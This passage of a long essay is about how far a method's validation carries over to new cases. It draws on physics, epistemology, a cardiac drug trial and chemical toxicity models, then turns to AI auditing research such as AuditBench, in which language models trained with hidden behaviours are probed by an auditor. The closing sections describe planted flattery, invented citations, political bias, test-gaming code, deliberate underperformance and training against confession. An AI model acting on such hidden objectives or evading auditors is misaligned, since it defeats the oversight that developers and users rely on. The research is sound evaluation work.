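Physicists more careful than Roxanne can have the same problem. Collins called their version the *experimenters' regress*, and his main example was the American physicist Joseph Weber's search for gravity waves. From 1969 Weber reported that large aluminium bars in his laboratories were vibrating as gravity waves passed through them. Other physicists built similar detectors and found nothing. Either Weber's detectors were producing false alarms or theirs were missing real waves. To find out which detectors were good, the physicists needed to know whether there were waves to detect, but they had built the detectors to answer that question. Collins contrasted this case with a powerful laser, which passes its test if it burns through concrete, because everyone agrees that a working one does that.

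Franklin's reply relies on calibration. Weber's critics sent pulses of known energy into the bars, and their method of analysis detected these pulses far better than Weber's did. If calibration settles which detector is better, the regress ends there, because experimenters can know they sent in a pulse without knowing whether gravity waves exist.

Weber admitted that his critics' analysis was better at finding the pulses, but answered that real gravity waves might have a different form, which his own analysis was better at detecting. His answer had some merit, because calibration shows how a detector responds to the known signal, and physicists must also assume that it responds similarly to the unknown one. The two signals must be alike in whatever affects the detector's response, such as strength, frequency and duration. Physicists have good reason to assume this for a spectrometer, because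 they know how it separates light and that it does so in the same way whatever substance the light comes from. But nobody had observed a gravity wave, so Weber's critics had to take its likely form from theory.

According to Franklin, the critics had other evidence besides calibration. They applied Weber's preferred analysis to their own data and still found no waves. They also found an error in one of his computer programs. And Weber had reported that his detector and another laboratory's had responded at the same moments, but because of a confusion about time zones, he was comparing recordings made about four hours apart. Franklin seems right that the physicists had good reasons to reject Weber's result. But these reasons came from several independent checks, and calibration alone would not have refuted it. The company's planted behaviours are also surrogate signals, but it has no theory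 as good as general relativity for predicting what the unknown signal looks like.

### Agreement between two imperfect sources

Testers who have an independent source of answers still have to allow for its mistakes. Suppose a method answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90 per cent of the time. The reference answers are also right 90 per cent of the time, and the two sets of errors are independent. Both are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the questions. Both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, where they also agree because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The method therefore matches the reference on 82 per cent of the questions, and a tester who takes the reference answers as correct will underestimate the method's accuracy by eight points.

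Now suppose the method and the reference are still right 90 per cent of the time but make the same errors. They agree on every question. They would also do so if both were right 60 per cent of the time, or 10 per cent, so we can't tell from perfect agreement how accurate either one is.

Most real cases lie between these extremes. Let *a* be the method's accuracy, *b* the accuracy of the reference answers, and *w* the share of questions on which both are wrong. Then both are right on a share *a* + *b* − 1 + *w*, and adding the questions on which both are wrong gives

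agreement = *a* + *b* − 1 + 2*w*.

| Method's accuracy | Reference's accuracy | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 1% (independent errors) | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% (identical errors) | 100% |
| 100% | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| 60% | 60% | 35% | 90% |

A perfect method can therefore have the same agreement score as one that is wrong 40 per cent of the time. Worse, a developer who picks methods by agreement will choose one that copies the reference's errors over one that makes none, because the copy scores 100 per cent and the perfect method scores 90.

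Agreement higher than the accuracy of the reference answers is also a warning sign. By the formula, *w* must then be more than half of the method's error rate, which means that most of the method's errors fall on questions where the reference answer is also wrong. Developers should therefore worry if their method agrees with 96 per cent of a large set of labels that they know from other evidence to be about 90 per cent accurate.

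### Language models graded by language models

Developers now often use one language model to judge the answers of others, and some validate the judge against labels from another language model. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review for economists, describes how cheap such labels have become. A model can classify millions of texts at almost no cost per text, and researchers can vary the model, the instructions and the scoring rules until they have many plausible versions of the same measurement. If the judge and the labeling model were trained on similar text and in similar ways, both may rate the same confident but wrong answer as correct. Their agreement is then closer to the second row of the table than to the first.

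In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often more than 350 models make the same mistakes. On the questions of one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models picking wrong answers at random on a question with four options would agree a third of the time. Models with the same developer or the same architecture tended to share more errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different developers.

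This is good evidence against assuming that errors are independent. It also suggests that switching to a stronger labelling model from another company may not remove the problem, although that model will probably make fewer errors. The finding does not give developers a value of *w* for their own judge, because the 60 per cent counts only questions that both models got wrong, and choosing among several options is a different task from grading an essay.

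People can measure the shared errors by checking a sample of the labels, but the sample has to include labels that the judge agrees with. Suppose that the judge and the labels agree on 960 answers out of 1,000. To save time, experts regrade only the 40 disagreements and find that the judge was right about 30 of them. The developers count all 960 agreed answers as correct and report an accuracy of 99 per cent. If the judge and the labels were both wrong about 96 of those 960, the judge's true accuracy is 89.4 per cent. If the experts had also regraded 50 of the agreed answers, chosen at random, they would have had only about a 0.5 per cent chance of finding no errors.

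Dell and Rambachan recommend random validation samples for this reason. With such a sample, researchers can estimate a model's errors directly instead of making assumptions about how the model works. They can then draw valid conclusions from its output even when the errors are biased in ways they don't understand. The sample helps only if the people who check it know the right answers. Researchers who cannot draw a random sample must rely on assumptions about how AI models behave in different settings. Dell and Rambachan say that researchers can test some of these assumptions with evidence, but that this remains a largely open area of research.

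### Experts, outcomes, proofs and planted facts

Human experts are the usual alternative to labels written by a model, and they can examine the real cases that the developers care about. They may still make some of the same errors as the judge, because language models learn common mistakes from human writing and because an expert who sees the judge's verdict first may be inclined to accept it. Experts should therefore work without seeing the verdict, though this does not help when nearly everyone in the field believes a false claim.

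Experts can also disagree because the question is unclear. Dell and Rambachan give the example of deciding whether a newspaper article is about economic policy uncertainty. Many definitions are reasonable, and each draws the boundary in a slightly different place, so two careful groups of experts could label the same articles differently without either making a mistake. For qualities that nobody can observe directly, such as trust, Dell and Rambachan recommend an approach that the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955. Researchers use theory to predict what the quality should go along with and what it should differ from, then check whether the measure fits that pattern. A measure of trust that only tracks people's incomes, for example, would fail. This check gives the experts' labels some outside support, but a measure may also fail it because the theory is wrong.

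Later events depend much less on anyone's judgment. Dell and Rambachan mention researchers who used AI to find a new feature in electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity, that predicts sudden cardiac death. Whether a patient later dies does not depend on how the researchers or their model read the recording. The company could similarly release a model and see whether it deletes records, but it would have to wait for the answers, and its own decisions would affect which ones it got. If it releases only the models that its tool reports as "absent", it may eventually discover some misses, but it will never learn how many of the models it held back were harmless. Even its count of misses will be too low if the models are good at hiding what they do.

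A formal proof can settle a mathematical question without waiting. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a small program checks that every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it rejects plausible but invalid steps that a language model and its judge might both accept. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended question, because a correct proof of the wrong statement will also pass. Formal proof is an excellent source of reference answers for mathematics and for some properties of software, but it can't determine whether an essay is persuasive or whether a model conceals its mistakes, because nobody knows how to state those questions formally.

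Planted facts are answers that testers know because they created the case. In September 2010, a few members of the teams running the LIGO and Virgo gravitational-wave detectors secretly added a false signal. Their colleagues found it and spent months analysing it as a possible discovery, and learned only in March 2011 that it was a test. The analysts could not have copied the answer from anyone, and the people who planted the signal knew what they had put in. But the people who planted it had calculated its form from theory, so the test still depended on real waves looking similar. Planting a behaviour in an AI model is less certain than adding a signal to a detector, because the training meant to instil it may fail.

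Testers can use planted cases to measure how well their experts spot faults. For example, they can hide a known fault in each of 50 transcripts and mix these with 200 real transcripts of a model at work. If the experts notice 40 of the 50 planted faults, they probably miss some real faults too, so the testers should not assume that every transcript the experts pass is clean. The 80 per cent detection rate applies to real faults only if they are about as easy to notice as the planted ones.

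## When a new task is of the same kind as the old ones

The argument from validation to a new task, like the use of planted faults to test experts, depends on how alike the cases are. Premise 4 requires the new task to resemble the validation cases in whatever the method's accuracy depends on. Any two tasks are alike in some ways and different in others, so someone has to judge which features matter. For example, the company's new model and its five test models are all language models from the same maker, but they differ in size, training and abilities.

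The five successes don't settle this. The testers fine-tuned all five models, which means they gave each finished model further training on a small set of chosen examples. The results therefore fit both "the tool finds hidden behaviours" and the narrower "the tool finds behaviours planted by fine-tuning". But if the new model deletes the records of its mistakes, it learned to do so in its ordinary training. The broader description implies that the tool will find this behaviour, while the narrower one gives no reason to expect that.

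### Goodman's riddle

The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a pure version of this difficulty in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing *grue* if it is green and somebody examines it before some future time *T*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far was green, and therefore also grue. If these emeralds support the claim that all emeralds are green, they seem to support equally well the claim that all are grue. Yet the two claims conflict about emeralds that nobody examines before *T*, which would have to be blue to be grue.

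The same trick works for methods. A method is *graccurate* if it is right on every task someone tried it on before today and wrong on every other task. A perfect record so far fits both an accurate method and a graccurate one.

Goodman argued that "grue" can't be dismissed as artificial just because its definition mentions a time. He defined a second word, *bleen*, which applies to things that are blue if examined before *T* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before *T*, and bleen otherwise", so to them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a time. Goodman's solution was to prefer *entrenched* words, those that people have often used in making predictions. Willard Van Orman Quine suggested instead that "green" names a natural kind and "grue" does not. Norton objects that there is no universal account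 of natural kinds, and that in practice scientists consult the current theories of their subject to find out which kinds are natural.

"Graccurate" is easy to dismiss as an artificial term, but the company's choice is harder because "planted by fine-tuning" describes a real process that could well affect whether the tool succeeds. Entrenchment doesn't help much, since nobody has a long history of making predictions about hidden behaviours in AI models.

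### One run of the tool, many types of process

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, raise a related objection to Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In their example, Smith sees a maple tree through her window and believes that there is a maple nearby. The events in her eyes and brain happen only once, and only a repeatable type of process can be reliable. But Smith's process belongs to endlessly many types, including seeing, recognising a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identifying a tree behind a solid obstruction. The last of these usually goes badly, although here the obstruction is a window. Conee and Feldman ask which type has to be reliable for Smith's belief to be justified.

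Conee and Feldman require any answer to follow a general rule, so that nobody can first decide whether a belief is justified and then pick a type to match. The rule must also give sensible verdicts, and must not assume what it is supposed to explain by using types such as "belief based on adequate evidence". Everyday types fail because they are too broad. A hasty glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden, but not a belief about how many leaves it has. Very narrow types fail too, because a type with only one member is perfectly reliable or perfectly unreliable, depending on whether that one belief is true. They examine types drawn from common sense, science and context, and call the prospects of a solution "worse than bleak".

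Bishop (2009), in *Why the generality problem is everybody's problem*, argues that this problem arises whenever someone trusts a result because they know the method is reliable, not only for philosophers who accept Goldman's theory. In one example, a doctor called Sandra must judge whether a heart-attack patient will die within 30 days without special treatment. She uses a published set of three questions, about blood pressure, age and a rapid heartbeat, because she knows it predicts better than doctors do. Her conclusion seems clearly justified.

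Bishop compares Sandra with Paula, who spends an afternoon balancing her chequebook. From noon until 4:55 she does a few thousand simple sums, and for the last five minutes she forms absurdly optimistic beliefs about her future. She defends these beliefs by saying that the process that produced her beliefs between noon and five is highly reliable. If she got 3,000 sums right and formed ten false beliefs about her future, that process was right 99.7 per cent of the time. Her reasoning has the same form as Sandra's, and it is obviously bad. Bishop concludes that if the generality problem has no solution, then no plausible theory of justification can explain why Sandra is justified and Paula isn't.

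A developer can repeat Paula's mistake without noticing. If it tests its tool on thousands of easy cases and a few hard ones, the combined accuracy may be very high however badly the tool does on the hard ones.

### Which error rate applies

Statisticians call this the *reference class problem*. An error rate describes a class of cases, and every case belongs to many classes with different rates. Suppose the company has now tried its tool on 100 models with known faults. Testers planted the faults in 80 of the models by fine-tuning. The other 20 developed their faults in ordinary training, and engineers found those faults without the tool. Ten of the fine-tuned models can work alone on a computer.

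| Class of test models | Faults found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| All test models | 90 of 100 | 90% |
| Fault planted by fine-tuning | 78 of 80 | 97.5% |
| Fault picked up in ordinary training | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Works alone on a computer | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Picked up its fault in ordinary training and works alone | 0 of 0 | unknown |

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This rules out the first row, but it doesn't settle whether to use the detection rate of 60 per cent or 90 per cent, because the new model belongs to both of those classes and neither contains the other. The narrowest class that the table describes has no members. The choice of rate matters a great deal. If half of comparable models have a hidden behaviour and the tool raises false alarms about 5 per cent of clean ones, then after a verdict of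 "absent" the probability that the new model has a hidden behaviour is about 10 per cent with a detection rate of 90 per cent, and about 30 per cent with a rate of 60 per cent.

Alan Hájek argued in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007) that people can't escape the problem by giving up the idea that probabilities are frequencies. Someone who treats them as degrees of belief, for instance, still needs a reason to base their belief about the new model on one row of the table rather than another. Hájek proposes treating conditional probabilities as basic. The tool then has one probability of finding a fault given that the fault came from ordinary training, and another given that the model works alone, but it has no detection rate apart from all such conditions. This removes the puzzle about which rate is the true one, though Hájek accepts that anyone who has to act must still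 decide which conditional probability to rely on.

### Dividing the class until nothing more matters

James Beebe proposed a rule for choosing the class in 2004, which *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* (Dutant and Olsson, 2013) describes in two steps. The first step groups processes that solve the same type of problem, by the same procedure, in systems with the same basic cognitive capacities. The second divides this class by any factor that changes the proportion of true beliefs. The relevant class is the broadest one that no such factor divides further. Distance and light both affect how often Smith's eyesight gives him true beliefs, so the class should include only cases with similar distance and light. It can include every day of the week, because the day makes no difference.

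This seems to be how a sensible tester would reason. In the company's table, the detection rate varies greatly with the source of the fault, so the class of all 100 models is too broad. The day of the week on which the testers ran the tool presumably doesn't affect the rate.

Taken literally, however, Beebe's rule removes the distinction between a reliable method and a correct result, as Dutant and Olsson prove. Suppose the tool is right in 80 per cent of some class of runs. The class can be divided into runs that gave the right verdict and runs that gave the wrong one. The tool is right in 100 per cent of the first group and 0 per cent of the second, so the division changes the rate and the rule requires it. The same argument applies to every class that contains both right and wrong verdicts. The rule therefore leaves only classes where the tool is always right or always wrong, which means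 that a lucky coin toss counts as the product of a perfectly reliable process. Ignoring small changes in the rate doesn't help, because the tool's accuracy in the whole class always differs by at least 50 percentage points from its accuracy in one of the two groups.

Wesley Salmon, whose work on probability Beebe drew on, had already anticipated this problem and allowed only divisions that someone can make without referring to the outcome in question. Dutant and Olsson agree that this restriction blocks their proof, but they find another fault in the revised rule. Suppose that Smith calls any tree with biggish leaves a maple. She will usually be right near maple trees, and "near maple trees" doesn't refer to whether her belief is true. Under the revised rule, her careless habit therefore counts as reliable whenever she is near maples. They conclude that the rule measures how likely a belief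 is to be true in its particular circumstances, not how good the method is.

That objection is serious for a theory of justification. It matters less to the company, which does want to know how likely this verdict is to be true. But the company can divide its cases only by features it can check before it knows the answer. For example, a tool that always reports "present" is always right on models with hidden behaviours, but that doesn't help someone who doesn't know whether the new model has one.

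Dutant and Olsson also show that the rule may select two classes instead of one. This seems harmless as long as the overlap of the two classes, which contains the case at hand, is a permissible class. No permissible part of an undivided class has a different rate from the whole, so both classes must have the same rate as their overlap, and therefore as each other.

A more ordinary difficulty with Beebe's rule is that each division leaves the company with fewer cases in the class, and the new model's class already has no past cases. The rule also covers every factor that makes a difference, including those nobody has thought to record. It describes the class whose error rate the company wants to know, but gives no way to estimate that rate when the new model is the only member.

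### Facts that license the inference

Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes enough to support a generalization, as when a chemist trusts one experiment on a new substance, while thousands of black crows prove very little about all crows. He wrote that whoever could answer this knew more of the philosophy of logic than the wisest of the ancients and had solved the problem of induction. Norton thinks the question has no general answer, only local ones that depend on facts such as the uniformity of elements. That uniformity makes it safe to infer the melting point of bismuth from a few samples, but the same inference about wax is fragile because wax is not an element. Even the uniformity of elements has exceptions, since sulfur has several forms with different melting points.

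*The Material Theory of Induction Stated and Illustrated* (Norton, 2014) uses Marie Curie's work on radium as its main example. Curie had to treat several tons of uranium-ore residue and carry out several thousand crystallisations to obtain a few tenths of a gram. Very few people had ever seen a crystal of radium chloride, yet she made a general claim about the form of its crystals, and Ernest Rutherford repeated it just as confidently in 1913.

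Chemists could do this because they had learned which properties of a crystal to generalise. All table salt crystals belong to the cubic system, which means that they have three perpendicular axes of equal length, but they are not all cubes. Salt can also form octahedra, which fit the same description, if it crystallises in the presence of urea. Crystallographers struggled to find such descriptions, and many doubted for a long time that crystal forms had any simple system. Five cube-shaped salt crystals support the right generalisation only for someone who already knows about crystal systems. Anyone else might infer that all salt crystals are cubes. The company has its five successes but no comparable theory to show how it should describe them.

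Norton advises moving the risk from the form of the inference to a definite claim about the world, which people can then investigate. Norton applies this to reliable methods too, because trusting a method includes believing that the world allows it to work. Nobody should expect a betting system to beat casino games designed to prevent this, for example. For the company, the claim might be that questioning reveals a model's hidden behaviour, however the model acquired it. This is more useful than asking whether the tool "generalises", because the company can test the claim on faults that models picked up in ordinary training. If the results are like those in the table, where the tool found only 12 of 20, the claim is doubtful and the company shouldn't rely on it.

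One objection is that people learn such facts by induction too, so each fact needs another to license it. Norton replies that this is how science proceeds. Chemists can give their reasons for believing that elements are uniform, then their reasons for those reasons, and nobody has shown that the chain is endless or circular. He admits that it's unclear how such chains end. This hardly matters in chemistry, where the chain is long and other work supports each part of it, but the company's chain may be a single plausible guess. Norton also holds that a fact can license an inference even if the person making it doesn't know the fact, so the company might be entitled to its conclusion without being able to show a customer that it is.

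### Comparing mechanisms stage by stage

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), a book about extrapolation in biology and social science, the philosopher Daniel Steel proposed a way to investigate how alike two cases are. One of his examples is aflatoxin B1, a poison from a mould that grows on peanuts and maize. The poison readily causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice, so toxicologists need to know which animal is the better guide to its effect on humans.

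In Steel's method, *comparative process tracing*, researchers follow the mechanism through its stages and compare the species where they are most likely to differ. Liver enzymes first turn aflatoxin into a highly reactive compound. Other enzymes then neutralise some of it, and the rest can bind to DNA and cause the mutations that lead to cancer. The important difference is at the neutralising stage, where mice have a very effective enzyme and rats and humans are much less well protected. Rats are therefore the better guide to humans, although a simple count of species would have been a tie.

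The company could trace its own mechanism in the same way. Something in a conversation or a job triggers the hidden behaviour, the behaviour affects what the model does, and the tool detects something wrong in the model's answers. In the test models, the trigger was a word or request in a question. In the new model, it is several hours of work, during which the tool sends the model no questions. So the tool will probably miss the behaviour, even if the two kinds of model are otherwise alike.

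Critics of animal experiments, such as Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks, have raised an objection that Steel calls the *extrapolator's circle*. To know that rats are a good model of humans, researchers must know that the mechanism is similar in both. But if they know enough about the mechanism in humans to say that, they could have worked out the effect on humans without the rats.

Steel replies that partial knowledge of humans can be enough. Researchers don't have to compare every stage, because earlier work on related animals shows where differences are common and where they are rare. They can also skip many early stages, because if upstream differences can affect the result only through a later stage, comparing the species at that stage is enough. For example, differences in how the liver processes aflatoxin should show up in the amount of DNA damage, which researchers can measure in people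 without waiting to see who develops cancer.

Jeremy Howick, Paul Glasziou and Jeffrey Aronson argued in 2013 that Steel's reply requires a lot of knowledge about mechanisms, that this knowledge is often incomplete, and that mechanisms sometimes behave in ways nobody predicted. The shortcut would also fail if there were a hidden second route to the outcome, because two species could match at the later stage and still differ in the result. Steel's reply therefore works best where biologists have studied many related species for decades. AI developers have much less evidence to use when they guess which stages are alike in two models that were trained differently.

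Comparing mechanisms is more useful to the company for finding a reason not to extend a validation. To show that its tool will work on the new model, the company would have to show that every relevant stage is similar, whereas a single stage that differs is enough to show that the tool may fail. The company can see that long jobs happen outside question-and-answer sessions without knowing what the new model hides, so this reasoning isn't circular.

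### Drugs that corrected the heartbeat

All these answers seem reasonable when the outcome is known. A medical failure from the 1980s is a harder test of them. Many people who survive a heart attack have premature beats that start in the heart's lower chambers, and people who have them frequently are more likely to die suddenly. Encainide and flecainide suppress these beats very effectively, and doctors prescribed them in the hope of preventing deaths. Their evaluation method was, in effect, to count the premature beats on a recording before and after treatment, and to take a large fall to mean that the drug was protecting the patient.

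The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this by counting deaths. It enrolled patients between six days and two years after a heart attack who averaged at least six premature beats an hour and whose hearts pumped less strongly than normal. The investigators first gave each patient one or more of the drugs openly, to find one that removed at least 80 per cent of the premature beats and at least 90 per cent of the short runs of rapid beats. Only patients who responded entered the main part of the trial, where they were randomly assigned to the successful drug or a placebo. Neither they nor their doctors knew which they were taking.

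The investigators stopped the part of the trial that used encainide and flecainide in April 1989. Debra Echt and her colleagues published the full results for these drugs in 1991, after an average follow-up of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
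| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs more than doubled the death rate, with about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. A difference this large in deaths from arrhythmia would arise by chance about four times in 10,000. The trial continued with a third drug, moricizine, until that drug also seemed harmful. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients without it.

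More validation of the old kind would not have revealed the danger, because the drugs had passed the doctors' test in every patient who entered the main part of the trial. The doctors' experience could even have misled them. Sidney Goldstein and colleagues (1995) later found that patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress were less likely to die of arrhythmia than those whose beats were hard to suppress. A doctor who saw that patients with good recordings lived longer might have credited the drug, even though these patients were at lower risk to begin with.

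Beebe's rule correctly identifies the mistake. The class "patients with few premature beats" is too broad because it combines people who naturally have few with people whose beats a drug has suppressed, and the two groups have different death rates. But nobody knew the death rate in the drug-treated group until the trial measured it. On Norton's account, the doctors lacked the fact they needed, because their inference required that reducing premature beats by any means prevents death, and they had good evidence only that frequent beats predict it.

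Steel's comparison would probably have given the clearest warning. Encainide and flecainide slow the electrical signals that spread through heart muscle, which can itself cause dangerous rhythms, especially in a damaged heart. So the drugs could cause death in a way that didn't involve the premature beats. Doctors already knew that such drugs sometimes made a patient's rhythm worse, and the investigators had excluded patients whose rhythm worsened during the opening phase. But knowing both ways the drugs could affect survival didn't show which effect was larger, and only a trial that counted deaths could settle that. Many informed doctors had expected a benefit, and Echt and colleagues still described the mechanism behind the extra deaths as unknown.

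### Stating the boundary in advance

Regulators of chemicals deal with the problem by requiring each method to come with a statement of where it applies. Testing every chemical on animals would be slow, costly and cruel, so toxicologists use computer models that predict a chemical's toxicity from its structure. These are known as quantitative structure–activity relationships, or QSARs. In 2004 the member countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) agreed on five principles for validating them. A model should have:

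1. a defined endpoint, meaning the effect that it predicts;
2. an unambiguous algorithm;
3. a defined domain of applicability;
4. appropriate measures of how well it fits its data, how stable it is and how well it predicts;
5. a mechanistic interpretation, if possible.

The *applicability domain* is the range of chemicals and effects for which the model predicts with its stated reliability. A prediction outside the domain may still be right, but the validation gives no reason to think so. Under REACH, the European Union's chemicals law, a prediction can replace a test only if the substance falls within the domain and the model meets several other conditions.

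A simple way to draw a domain is to record the lowest and highest value of each property among the chemicals used to build the model, and to accept any new chemical that lies between them. A more careful way is to calculate the new chemical's *leverage*, which measures how far it lies from the centre of the old ones compared with how widely they are spread. For a model that uses one property *x*, the leverage is

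*h* = 1/*n* + (*x* − *x̄*)² / Σ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)²,

where *n* is the number of chemicals used to build the model, *x̄* is their average and the sum runs over all of them. A common warning limit is 3*p*/*n*, where *p* is the number of quantities the model estimates from the data.

Suppose developers build a model that predicts toxicity to fish from log *P*, a measure of how much more readily a chemical dissolves in an oily liquid than in water. They use 20 chemicals with an average log *P* of 2, and the squared distances from that average add up to 20. The model estimates a slope and a starting value, so *p* is 2 and the limit is 0.3. A chemical with a log *P* of 4 has a leverage of 0.05 + 4/20 = 0.25 and is inside the domain. One with a log *P* of 6 has a leverage of 0.05 + 16/20 = 0.85 and is far outside it.

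The distance in this formula is useful only if the property is well chosen. Propanol and allyl alcohol differ by two hydrogen atoms and have almost the same log *P*, slightly above zero, so both lie inside this domain. But allyl alcohol is thousands of times as toxic to minnows, because their enzymes turn it into acrolein, a highly reactive poison. A developer who knows this can exclude chemicals that undergo such a reaction, or restrict the model to chemicals that harm fish in one particular way. The principle about mechanisms therefore matters, because a domain drawn without any knowledge of mechanisms may include chemicals whose toxicity the model predicts badly.

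Domains can also have gaps in the middle. If developers check each property separately, they will accept a chemical that combines a high value of one property with a low value of another, even if their data included no chemical like it. The company would make this mistake if its domain covered "faults planted or picked up in ordinary training" and "models that answer questions or work alone". The new model would satisfy both conditions, although no case in the table combines a fault from ordinary training with working alone. Toxicologists can detect such gaps by measuring how far a new chemical is from the nearest ones in the data, or how densely the data fill the space around it.

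Based on its original five models, the company could claim that its tool works on models that only answer questions, when testers planted the behaviours by fine-tuning and something in a question triggers them. It would have to write down this domain before using the tool on anything else. Otherwise, it can redraw the domain after each miss to exclude the missed model, and the tool will have a perfect record because the domain contains only the cases it got right. Dutant and Olsson's proof depended on the same move.

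## Auditing tools tested on AI models with planted behaviours

Researchers now do what the company did with its five models, but on a larger scale. They plant a behaviour in a language model, give the model to an auditor who doesn't know what the behaviour is, and see whether the auditor finds it. They can check the auditor's report because they chose the behaviour, whereas nobody has a list of everything an ordinary model picked up in training.

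The company's five successes didn't show whether a tool that works on one set of test models still works on models made differently. Some of these experiments also tested this, and the tools often failed on the other models.

### Testing the tools instead of the system

The reasoning behind this work is that it is easier to measure how well people catch an unsafe AI system than to measure how safe a system is. A system can seem to behave well when it doesn't, for example when it writes a plan too complicated for its reviewers to judge. And some of the situations where a failure would matter most are too dangerous to use as tests. Testers can avoid both problems by trying their tools on harmless models whose faults they know. Aerospace engineers similarly test rocket parts in wind tunnels and pressure chambers before launch.

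A set of such problems is called a *testbed*. It should be much easier to grade than the real problem, but similar enough that success on the testbed predicts success on the real problem. Models with planted behaviours are one example. Another is used to study whether developers can make a model honest on questions no human can check. They can train it to be honest on questions a ten-year-old can check, then see whether it stays honest on questions that take a PhD to check.

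The argument is right about which question is easier, but answering the easy question helps with the hard one only if the testbed resembles the real problem, which is premise 4. Wind-tunnel engineers know from fluid dynamics how the air around a small model relates to the air around a full-sized rocket, but nobody has a similar theory of how planted behaviours relate to the real problem.

A testbed should at least be hard to game. In the TrojAI benchmark, the task is to tell which neural networks contain a trojan, a response that somebody has hidden in the network and that a particular trigger sets off. One method did well by searching for simple triggers, because most of the triggers in the benchmark happened to be simple. Its inventors didn't need to cheat, but they relied on a feature of the test cases that a real attacker could easily avoid.

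The models in a testbed should also differ from one another in every respect that isn't part of the analogy. Someone wondering whether a vaccine will work on them would learn more from a trial on thousands of different people than from a trial on the one person most like them. Similarly, if nobody knows which test model is most like the model a company wants to release, it is better to use many different test models than a single carefully chosen one.

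### From one test model to 56

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues organised an *auditing game*. They trained a model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and asked four teams to investigate it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. This shows that auditors can find a hidden objective, but it gives only a rough idea of how often. Even for this one model, three successes in four are compatible with a true success rate from 19 to 99 per cent, and for hidden objectives in general, the game is a single case. The same teams can't play it again, because they now know the answer. Jordan Taylor and colleagues (2025) found in another game that questioning models was not enough to identify those that deliberately underperformed.

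Sheshadri and colleagues built a much larger test. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The behaviours included flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team planted each behaviour in four ways, making 56 models. Half of the models learned from example conversations that showed the behaviour, and half from invented documents that described it. Within each half, some models then received a weaker form of training against confessing the behaviour, and others a stronger form.

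The auditor, a language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each test model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and succeeded if a separate model judged that any of them matched the planted behaviour. When it could only hold ordinary conversations, it succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0 per cent. This tool had a helper model write the openings of up to 100 varied texts, made the test model continue them, and gave the auditor the results.

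The 58.0 per cent is an average over groups with very different results. On models that had learned from documents, the auditor with this tool succeeded 86.6 per cent of the time after the weaker training against confessing, and 82.6 per cent after the stronger. Its average on models that had learned from conversations was therefore only about 31 per cent. The hardest group had learned from conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. On that group, nine of the 12 tools made the auditor less successful than it was with no extra tool, and none raised its success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points.

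A plausible reason for the difference is that the best tool asks a model to continue plain text, and the models on which it did so well had learned their behaviour from plain text. Another successful tool made the test model write the user's side of a conversation. One of the planted behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic, and under this tool the model invented users who said they worked there, as users in its training conversations had done. The auditor followed this clue and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 investigations of one version of the model and 14 of 16 of another. A behaviour from ordinary training would probably not come with such a small and recognisable set of examples, so these results are likely to overstate how well the tools would detect it.

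Sparse autoencoders brought little benefit on any type of model across the 56 models. But on one model that was sceptical of laws regulating AI, the auditor succeeded in eight of 16 investigations with them, up from one without. A company that had tested the tool only on that model could have overestimated how much it would help with others. The model was also one of 12 on which the researchers had adjusted their tools, so it was not a fresh test.

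AuditBench also has no negative controls, since all 56 of its models have a planted behaviour. The ten guesses make this worse, because an auditor that lists ten suspicions about every model will find many planted behaviours even though its suspicions about a new model will be very weak evidence.

### Tools that find evidence the auditor doesn't use

Some tools did not help the auditor, even though the researchers found good evidence when they examined the tools' output directly. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the *tool-to-agent gap*. Sometimes the auditor hardly used the tool. One tool let the auditor have the test model continue plain text, but the auditor had to write the openings itself. It never used this tool in two-thirds of the investigations.

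In other cases, the auditor saw the evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One test model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that gave the expected answers to the known tests. Sparse autoencoders showed features connected with competitive programming, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became much more cheerful as a conversation went on. The auditor read summaries that described exactly this change but mistook it for flattery.

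A tool can also mislead the auditor. One altered the test model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, and the model then often confessed to faults it didn't have. The auditor spent its time on these false confessions, and its success rate was 22.3 per cent, compared with 35.5 per cent with conversation alone.

The tool therefore needs to be validated together with whoever uses it, just as PCAST counted a fingerprint examiner's errors as part of the method's. A company could confirm that its tool produces excellent evidence about every test model and still get a poor audit. But this gap between the evidence and the audit's results may also make a good tool look worse than it is. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable auditors may need less help to use their tools well.

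### The same behaviours planted in different ways

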